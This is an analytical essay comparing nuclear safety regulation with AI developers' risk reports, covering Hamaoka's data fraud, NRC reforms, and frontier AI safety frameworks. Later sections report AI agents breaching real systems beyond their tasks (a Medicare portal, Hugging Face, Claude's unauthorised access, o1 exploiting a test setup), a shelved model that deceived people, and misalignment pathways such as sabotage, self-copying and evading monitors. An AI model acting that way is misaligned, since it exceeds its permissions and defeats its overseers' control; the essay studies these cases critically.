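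In 2013, Shuhei Nomura and colleagues reported that residents of five nursing homes near the plant died at 2.7 times the usual rate after the evacuation. The increase varied greatly between homes, and careful preparation and good care seemed to reduce it. In 2017, a British group led by Philip Thomas compared the cost of relocating people with the years of life it saved, and concluded that none of the long-term relocation at Fukushima had been worthwhile.

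That conclusion benefits from hindsight. In March 2011 nobody knew how much more radioactive material would escape, and the government's adviser was describing a case that could force the evacuation of Tokyo. But officials didn't have to move frail patients without doctors or a destination, and could have let some of them shelter until transport was ready. A worst-case analysis limited to radiation would have missed most of the deaths this accident caused, so operators should also include the harm done by the emergency response.

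Nuclear power also looks very safe per unit of electricity. Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, puts its death rate at about 0.03 per terawatt-hour, including Chernobyl and the evacuation deaths at Fukushima, against about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. Adding 10,000 eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl would raise the nuclear figure to roughly 0.13, and coal's would still be nearly 200 times higher. Closing reactors can therefore kill people if coal or gas replaces them. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that higher electricity prices after Japan's shutdowns caused at least 1,280 deaths in 21 cities by 2014, because people heated their homes less.

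These figures are a strong argument against closing a sound plant out of general fear. They are a weaker argument against precautions at a particular plant, because an average over seventy years is little help in judging the risk at one site whose generators could be flooded, and precautions such as watertight doors do not noticeably raise heating bills. The criticism is also weaker for an industry whose worst accident could be much larger than any it has had, because past deaths would then be a poor guide to future ones.

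### Hamaoka's representative wave

Japan has wanted to restart its reactors, and their owners have lost money while waiting. Chubu Electric shut down Hamaoka, its only nuclear plant, in 2011 at the government's request. The plant is on a stretch of the Pacific coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two of its reactors. To get approval from the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which replaced NISA, it had to state the strongest shaking the plant might face.

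Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 earthquake waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. According to The Independent, the company admitted in January 2026 that staff might have chosen the wave deliberately to make the plant seem safer and speed up the review. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that outside lawyers investigated and found that employees had first picked the wave they wanted, then selected 19 others that made it look average. The lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

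The regulator's check was meant to limit the company's discretion, but it covered only the choice among 20 waves, not how the company selected those 20. An engineer who can run hundreds of simulations and submit a few can make almost any wave look typical. Reviewers could have made this much harder by asking for every simulation, or by fixing the conditions before the company ran any.

Chubu Electric's data manipulation began by 2012 at the latest, and senior managers dismissed whistleblowers' warnings in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Staff had felt pressured by delays to the restart. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reported that the fraud continued after the NRA opened its investigation. The company also overwrote data, and the NRA's chairman said he suspected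 a cover-up, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026).

TEPCO's managers put off acting on an alarming figure that their engineers had calculated. Chubu's staff made sure that no such figure appeared. They were working under the stricter rules that Japan adopted because of Fukushima, which made an honest figure more expensive for the company.

In September Chubu withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman resigned. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that the company gave the government an improvement plan in November. *Hamaoka N-Plant Safety Screenings Could Face Lengthy Delay* (2026) reports that on 9 December the NRA's commissioners agreed to withhold reviews of Hamaoka even if Chubu reapplied. The commissioners provisionally placed the case in the most serious of their four classes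 of violation.

### Faster licensing in the United States

Chubu's staff were responding to pressure from their own managers, whereas in the United States the pressure for speed comes from the president. In May 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to propose a wholesale revision of its rules within nine months and finish it within 18 (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). The government wants new reactors approved within 18 months and nuclear capacity quadrupled by 2050.

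In March 2026 NRC officials said they would meet the deadline of 23 November (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the overhaul of the agency's rules to last well into 2027 (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). The first major change to the reactor rules, made in October, lets companies support their applications with test data from the energy and war departments' demonstration reactors (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

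According to NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), the agency had already published a much broader proposal in July and, as of August, expected to publish the final version in December. The proposal would sort the events that start accidents by how often they happen. Events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years would belong to the design basis. Designers would study rarer events with realistic assumptions, down to a "threshold of credibility" of once in a million reactor-years. They could ignore events rarer than that unless another rule covered them.

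In 1967, F. R. Farmer objected to dividing accidents into credible and incredible ones, and his objection still applies. Fifty kinds of event that each happened once in 1.1 million years would all fall below the threshold, yet one of them would happen about every 22,000 years. One good safeguard in the draft is that analysts must use the upper end of the uncertainty range. TEPCO's last estimate for a flood above the level of the site was slightly less than once in 10,000 years. The upper end of that estimate would almost certainly have been more than once in 10,000 years, which would have put the flood inside the design basis.

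In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2026) supported the proposal overall but suggested adding limits on consequences to those on frequency. It also doubted the draft guidance's claim that any plant following the rules automatically has enough defence in depth. The claim holds for the large water-cooled reactors the rules were written for, but perhaps not for new designs with other coolants and little operating history.

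In November 2026 the NRC narrowed its advisory committee's reviews to novel designs and the issues that matter most for safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman welcomed the change. The committee had raised the alarm about molten cores in 1966, when its reviews included Dresden III, a copy of an approved reactor. A committee that reviewed only novel designs might never have looked at it.

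The NRC also wants to drop the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", while keeping the legal dose limits. Nieh says this only removes ambiguity (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The change mostly concerns everyday exposure rather than severe accidents.

The agency's independence matters more for those. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says Trump's orders have compromised it, partly because the White House must now approve rule changes. Nieh told Murphy that the NRC still makes its own decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it, but nobody can test that promise until a review runs past that deadline.

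Demand for electricity from AI data centres is one reason for the hurry to approve new reactors. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies are pressing regulators to abandon established safety principles without tested replacements. They note that the companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. They also worry that AI companies are investing in the firms that will supply their reactors, which could give the AI companies a stake in quick approval.

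Some companies also want language models to draft licensing documents. Guerra and Khlaaf think this cannot serve the purpose of licensing, which is to reason about whether a plant is safe and explain why. This is too sweeping a claim about what the models can do, since they keep improving and could help reviewers find errors. The stronger objection is that an operator has to understand its own safety case. The Nimrod's safety case failed partly because people approved documents they had not read, and software that produces documents faster would make that easier.

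## What AI developers say about their worst cases, 2023–2026

AI companies, whose demand for electricity is one reason for the hurry to license new reactors, also write safety documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy on catastrophic risks in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, explain in some detail which abilities would make a model dangerous. They say much less about how an accident would unfold, and almost nothing about how likely it is.

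### Thresholds instead of accidents

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer plans to add safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four:

- a model could significantly help people with a basic science degree to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage;
- a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind;
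- people rely heavily on a model that could sabotage important work and make a later catastrophe much more likely;
- AI could automate or greatly speed up research in sensitive fields, including AI itself.

Anthropic defines the research threshold most precisely. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, so that two years' progress fits into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency would each normally triple in a year, a ninefold gain together, the threshold would be an 81-fold gain in a year.

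The AEC's Reactor Safeguard Committee did something similar in 1950, when it based the size of the empty area around a reactor on the reactor's power. Power was easy to measure, and the committee did not have to agree on how an accident would start. Similarly, a developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before it has hurt anyone. But distance protected people from a release regardless of its cause, while most AI safeguards work against particular dangers. A filter that blocks questions about weapons won't stop an AI agent (a model that uses software to carry out tasks by itself) from breaking into a hospital's computers, so developers still need to know which accidents to guard against.

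Developers can also move a threshold as their models approach it. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that its models might help attackers significantly but did not meet the new definition. The new wording is more precise and may describe the danger better, but NASA's managers also had a plausible argument each time they accepted more damage to the O-rings.

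GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic accepts that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument may be right, but the company is no longer committed to pausing if it crosses a threshold.

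### What the documents leave out

The table shows how fully the main documents answer the four questions about a worst case. It uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Document | Sequence | Harm | Likelihood | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Types of danger | Threats to human existence or global stability; for new weapons, at least as bad as COVID-19 | None given | None given |
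| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | Eight ways a model could cause harm by misbehaving, plus two other types of danger | Catastrophic harm, without a figure | Words such as "low" | Mainly that current models are not capable enough |
| OpenAI's framework | Broad routes to harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None given | None given |
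| Google DeepMind's framework | Broad routes to harm | "Severe harm", without a figure | None given | None given |

OpenAI gives the clearest measure of harm. Google DeepMind's staff considered how a model could do severe damage in fields such as weapons and hacking, then set each threshold at the minimum ability a model would need to do it. The company's framework mostly presents these thresholds rather than the sequences of events used to set them.

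OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly publish test results for one model at a time. Anthropic also promises a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, so what it says about its worst cases is the easiest to examine.

### "Very low" times "somewhat low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August is 186 pages long and covers misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions or clear ethical standards. Anthropic lists eight ways in which such a model could contribute to a catastrophe:

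- putting too little effort into safety research;
- sabotaging particular safety research;
- hiding flaws in code for later models to use;
- tampering with later models' training data;
- copying itself to outside computers;
- running undetected inside the company;
- undermining research at other AI developers;
- undermining decisions in major governments.

A guide on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, explains how Anthropic combines its judgements. For each type of misalignment, the company multiplies the chance that it occurs, the harm it would do and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It then adds up the results. WASH-1400 multiplied probabilities along its event trees in much the same way, but Anthropic uses words:

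| Type of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in a wide range of situations | Very low | Not given | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low, for chance and harm together | See left | Low |

Probabilities described as "very low" and "somewhat low" cannot be multiplied without assigning numbers to them. If the terms mean 1 in 100 and 3 in 10, the product is 3 in 1,000. If they mean 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, the product is 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times lower.

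Anthropic also gives its overall risk rating in words without numerical ranges, so readers can't tell how large a change in the rating is. In 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk from misalignment "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected a document on two newer models because its summary had called the risk "low" while the main text called it "very low". Seven weeks later the company raised its rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but changed the rating because it had become less certain.

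The AEC's staff found the agency's accident probabilities of the 1960s useless, but nuclear analysts later learned to publish a range with each estimate. Anthropic could do the same if it is concerned that numbers would be falsely precise. A wide range would at least show readers how uncertain the company is.

Several of the report's other claims also depend on its claim that the models are unlikely to be able to misbehave undetected. If that claim is wrong, the same ability could hide a fault from testers and get it past the safeguards, which would be a common-cause failure. Monitoring can miss misbehaviour and may become harder as models improve. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

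Anthropic argues for a limit on the grounds that current models could not get everything right that a catastrophe would require. This resembles citing the amount of radioactive material in a reactor core as a limit, except that models become more capable between reports, while a core doesn't grow. The company also claims that its list of dangers is sufficient. The LessWrong guide describes the argument for this as unsatisfying because it amounts to having tried hard to think of other dangers. The reviewers of WASH-1400 considered it impossible in principle to prove that such a list was complete.

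### A gap in the filters

Anthropic's report contains good evidence that its earlier analysis was incomplete. The company uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. For eleven months until April 2026, the filters did not run on the systems that outside contractors used to rate the models' answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. This was a common-cause failure, because one internal setting had switched off both the filters and the records that could have revealed the gap.

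Anthropic had a model search the exchanges for harmful content. It flagged 1,197, most of them from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the test exchanges, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the actual risk. But it retroactively raised its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low", and said it now considered "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

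Few nuclear operators in earlier decades volunteered anything like this. TEPCO avoided safety improvements before 2011 partly because it feared they would make people doubt its plants. Anthropic also published one of its own models' criticisms of the report, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".

Outside reviewers have also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In February, Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR saw extensive unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but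 thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was much lighter. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is in a weaker position than the HSE inspectors who could forbid an oil platform from operating.

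### Percentages from executives

Some executives give probabilities that their companies' documents do not contain. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25 per cent. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, had put the chance of annihilation at 20 per cent earlier that year. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has declined to give a number but calls the risk "non-zero".

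Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*, reports that Altman, of OpenAI, would accept some hacks, scams and misuse in exchange for AI's benefits, but not a serious loss of control.

Amodei's 25 per cent is compatible with his company's rating of "low". He was talking about every developer and all future models, while the risk report covers one company's models on one date. A 1.4 per cent chance of disaster in every six-month period, which many people would call low, would add up to about 25 per cent over ten years. Developers could show whether they are reasoning this way by publishing both figures and explaining how they relate.

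Anthropic warned investors in documents for its share sale that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). The warning is closer to Amodei's view than to the tone of the company's risk reports. But securities law gives companies a strong reason to list every serious risk, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic thinks that outcome is likely.

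### Tegmark's Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI, which he himself estimated at 90 per cent. He named this probability the "Compton constant", after the limit of three in a million attributed to Arthur Compton, who probably never calculated it. Tegmark told the Guardian that it was not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He hoped that if several published similar figures, governments would find the political will to agree on safety rules.

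The estimate drew on work with three students, published as *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). They had weaker AI models try to oversee stronger ones in four simple games, and measured how success changed with the gap in ability. For a gap equivalent to a chess player scoring about ten times as many points as a weaker opponent, they estimated that the overseers would succeed 9 to 52 per cent of the time, depending on the game.

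Such a calculation could start from these results. To estimate the probability of losing control of a real system, however, it would have to assume that the games resemble that system, that developers rely on this kind of oversight and that a failure could not be corrected. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could measure or calculate most of the physical quantities they needed, and deliberately overestimated the one they lacked. Nobody has equivalent quantities for AI, so two honest companies could calculate very different constants. Publishing the calculations would still be useful, because critics could see which assumption caused the difference.

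### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives catastrophic risk a legal definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
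- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The developers' own definitions of catastrophe start at much greater harm than California's. OpenAI's damage figure is hundreds of times the state's. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls its plain meaning, such as a threat to human existence, and covers the legal definition in separate documents. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California law but would fall below the level that either company's main policy describes.

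SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, and to send the state government summaries of the risk from models they use internally. It does not require them to describe an accident or estimate its probability. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027.

The European Union comes closer to asking developers to state a worst case. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must write risk scenarios, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. They must cover at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and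 harmful manipulation.

That covers sequence, harm and likelihood, though the code lets developers give their estimates in words. Under the code, developers also send the full analysis to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. People living near American reactors in 1965 were in a similar position, since Congress knew that the damage estimates had risen but the residents did not know the figures.

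### What safety-case specialists object to

Anthropic's August report resembles a safety case because it supports its conclusion with numbered claims and evidence. AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, have taken up the idea of safety cases since 2024. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. The researchers justify safety cases by their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a reason to use them only if AI researchers also adopt those industries' techniques.

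Their main complaint is that AI researchers have mostly written about whether a finished model is safe to release, while engineers in other industries start a safety case when they begin designing a system and keep it up to date until they retire it. The three argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash during tests. For an AI model, those decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to build a more capable design whose reasoning is harder to follow.

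Feakins and colleagues also found weak arguments. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on test results, with no explanation of why those results establish it. Feakins and colleagues think a developer's culture matters more as models become more powerful and harder to understand, whereas other researchers have implied that arguments about culture matter only for less capable models.

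The complaint about timing is strong, although AI developers would struggle to address it fully. An aircraft designer can explain what each part does, but AI developers train their models and often cannot explain a particular behaviour, so their safety argument has to rely more on tests. They can still record why they made each training decision and what effect they expected it to have.

The specialists are less convincing about "risk cases", in which someone argues that a system is dangerous. They object to writing these alongside safety cases because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered the method and rejected it. That rejection doesn't show that risk cases are useless, and it might have helped if someone had been assigned to argue that the Nimrod aircraft would catch fire.

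Some AI researchers dislike safety cases for a different reason. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, who thinks that arguing for safety distorts people's judgement and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that preparing a proper safety case does involve collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that a safety case written only to confirm a decision is the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave criticised.

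### The agents that broke in

In 2026 AI developers' agents began to cause incidents outside the developers' systems. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July an OpenAI agent under test hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

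Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfigured external test environment had given the models internet access. According to Mowshowitz, the models had this unintended access 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

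OpenAI's 2025 framework did not describe an accident like the Medicare breach. It treated hacking mainly as something people might use a model to do. It listed "undermining safeguards" and long-range autonomy as research subjects but set no thresholds for them. Anthropic's eight pathways don't quite cover such an accident either. Mowshowitz objects that they concern models doing deliberate damage, while in the OpenAI incidents models mostly caused harm incidentally as they pursued some other goal.

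OpenAI had, however, published a precursor in its *o1 System Card* (2024), which describes a hacking exercise in which the target computer failed to start. The model found a mistake in the setup of the testers' own system and used it to get the answer. OpenAI called this benign but noted that the model had gathered extra resources to reach its goal in an unexpected way. Like the operators at Davis-Besse in 1977, the testers had seen the first steps of a later incident under conditions that made those steps harmless.

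A policy about thousands of deaths can reasonably leave out a minor data breach, but the nuclear industry also concentrated on the largest accident it planned for, a broken pipe, and then a small leak led to a core melt. The agents in these incidents went beyond their tasks and accessed systems without permission, some of them unnoticed for weeks. A catastrophe involving a misaligned model could start the same way. Analysts could study OpenAI's 19 cases as the NRC studied accident precursors in 1982, by asking what else would have had to go wrong in each case for the harm to be severe.

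Such cases might go unreported under SB 53. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its definition of these incidents mostly requires a death, an injury or a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach may well have met none of these conditions.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers plan to prevent accidents but neglect what happens when prevention fails. The three-month delay in telling Australia also supports this argument. In nuclear terms, developers have little at level 5 of defence in depth. Mengesha's example is a model that copies itself to outside computers but cannot improve itself, for which no existing policy has a clear response. A public authority could keep a list of such scenarios and have developers, cloud companies and governments file plans for what they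 would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would also need to test these plans, as BP's spill plan shows.

### Stopping, and asking for rules

Developers have also slowed their own work in response to safety findings. On 7 August OpenAI said it had paused parts of development of a model called Astra, which had crossed its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Eleven days later, after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI said it would slow down while it overhauled its research and training systems, X-Risk Daily reported.

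In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model fell short of the company's alignment standards. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. Unlike NASA's managers, who waived their own constraint before every shuttle launch from mid-1985 until Challenger, OpenAI kept to its standard even though competitors were releasing models. This is evidence that its internal tests can stop a product. OpenAI did not need a stated worst case to do this, because it only had to decide that the model behaved too badly to sell.

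Anthropic has also activated part of its scaling policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. This did not satisfy its critics, and the day before the company's shares began trading in November, researchers including Nobel laureates published a statement about the risks it was taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks, whose organisation led the statement, count more than 1,000 signatories in *AISN #86* (2026).

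In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same month, Amodei called for a law that would make risk assessments mandatory, require outside testing and put evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable because large companies can afford such rules more easily than small ones, but the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own work.

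Requiring developers to assess risk would not by itself make them state a worst case. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers be required to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, but this could still leave them free to report only a threshold and a word such as "low". The EPA avoided this problem with chemical plants by prescribing the accident, down to the wind speed, so owners had to calculate how far the gas would travel.

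## Whether nuclear standards suit AI developers, 2023–2026

The EPA could prescribe an accident for chemical plants to analyse because each plant holds a known quantity of a known substance. AI developers have nothing so simple to measure. Even so, several people have urged them to copy the nuclear industry, while others think the technologies are too different for that to work.

### Robinson's resignation

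David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and gave his reasons in The Atlantic. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He argued that its mistakes were becoming more dangerous as its models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026). One person's mistake would then not be enough to cause a disaster.

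OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures would add some of the layers Robinson wanted. But he had also complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next", and OpenAI did not say how much more time it would give to planning.

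Robinson, who is not a programmer, doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe when he joined OpenAI in 2023, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026). Three years later he could no longer dismiss the idea. His account is more reliable on how OpenAI prepares for a launch than on what its future models might do.

Heidy Khlaaf, who used to assess nuclear plants and later co-wrote the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), made a similar comparison in 2023. DailyAI reported her saying that a nuclear plant needs thousands of documents to certify its safety, and contrasted this with the simple "cards" on which AI companies described their models. Some developers now publish far more, including Anthropic's 186-page risk report. Length proves little, though, since BP's 582-page oil spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses, which do not live there.

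### Hostages with competitors

Robinson wants governments to regulate AI companies. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj agrees that government rules are essential but asks whether the companies could act sooner on their own. He calls the largest companies hostages of one another and offers the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint.

The American version of that blueprint is INPO, whose members also knew that an accident at one company could hurt them all. But Bhardwaj points out that if one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow. INPO's members faced little of that pressure, because most American electricity companies had regional monopolies and so lost no customers by telling each other about their mishaps.

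INPO was also backed by a regulator that could close a plant. AI companies' current arrangement is much weaker. On 29 September their executives signed a "morally binding" pledge at the White House. According to Görgen's *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026), the pledge recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the pledge needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

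Even INPO can inspect only the companies that join. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups were reluctant to join in April.

### Liability and records

In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue that courts and insurers could also push AI developers to be careful. They cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors were equally careless. A voluntary safety standard could help a court decide what precautions were reasonable.

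Kierans and colleagues also want to apply to AI a rule from nuclear law that makes a plant's operator liable for harm done by outsiders if its security was inadequate. An AI developer would then be responsible if thieves stole a model or customers misused one. The rule suits theft better than misuse, because a nuclear operator decides who enters its plant, while a developer sells access to huge numbers of strangers.

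They also ask developers to record which risks they accepted and why, to prevent what two researchers on Japan's nuclear industry called "strategic overlooking", in which an organisation follows its procedures while ignoring uncomfortable knowledge. TEPCO's decision in 2008 to wait for more research on tsunamis would have been harder to overlook if the company had written down its reasons and shown them to its regulator.

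The suggestion that a cap on liability could encourage companies to adopt strict standards is less convincing. The Price-Anderson Act's cap helped persuade electricity companies to build reactors, but the companies met safety standards because they needed a licence. A cap also reduces what a company stands to lose from its worst accident.

### What researchers have borrowed

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many are about weapons, the rivalry between states or international agreements. A newer group looks at domestic safety rules, often comparing nuclear power with aviation, medicines and finance. Its recommendations include:

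- setting acceptable levels of risk in advance and making developers demonstrate that they stay below them;
- giving one regulator the job of oversight and enough technical staff to do it;
- deciding beforehand which incidents companies must report.

Saarinen (2026), in *Invisible Risk*, reaches similar recommendations from a study of Chernobyl.

Hatz finds this newer group quite optimistic. That may be partly because Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so writers who think nuclear history has little to teach AI companies were less likely to be included.

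The review covers the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology: software is harder to detect than uranium, AI develops faster than institutions can respond, private companies lead the work, and governments have no shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it shows that a nuclear method will not work for AI. Some of the 43 works use nuclear ideas to find new problems. For example, Stafford and colleagues combined a model of an arms race with one of commercial competition and found that spending on safety could increase the risk by encouraging companies to deploy less mature systems sooner.

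### Fermi's pile

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nuclear-style procedures would do little good, because AI developers don't understand their own systems well enough. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would wipe out humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example, in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, is the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built it in 1942 by stacking uranium and 45,000 graphite blocks under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. It had no containment building and was in the middle of a city. Yudkowsky and Soares credit its safety to Fermi's grasp of the physics.

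A chain reaction grows if each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission. Fermi raised this average no higher than about 1.0006. At about 1.0065, the reaction could have grown without waiting for delayed neutrons, the kind of threshold the Chernobyl reactor crossed. Fermi correctly predicted which movement of the control rod would make the reaction start to grow. The reaction then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, multiplying by about 16,000, before he shut it down.

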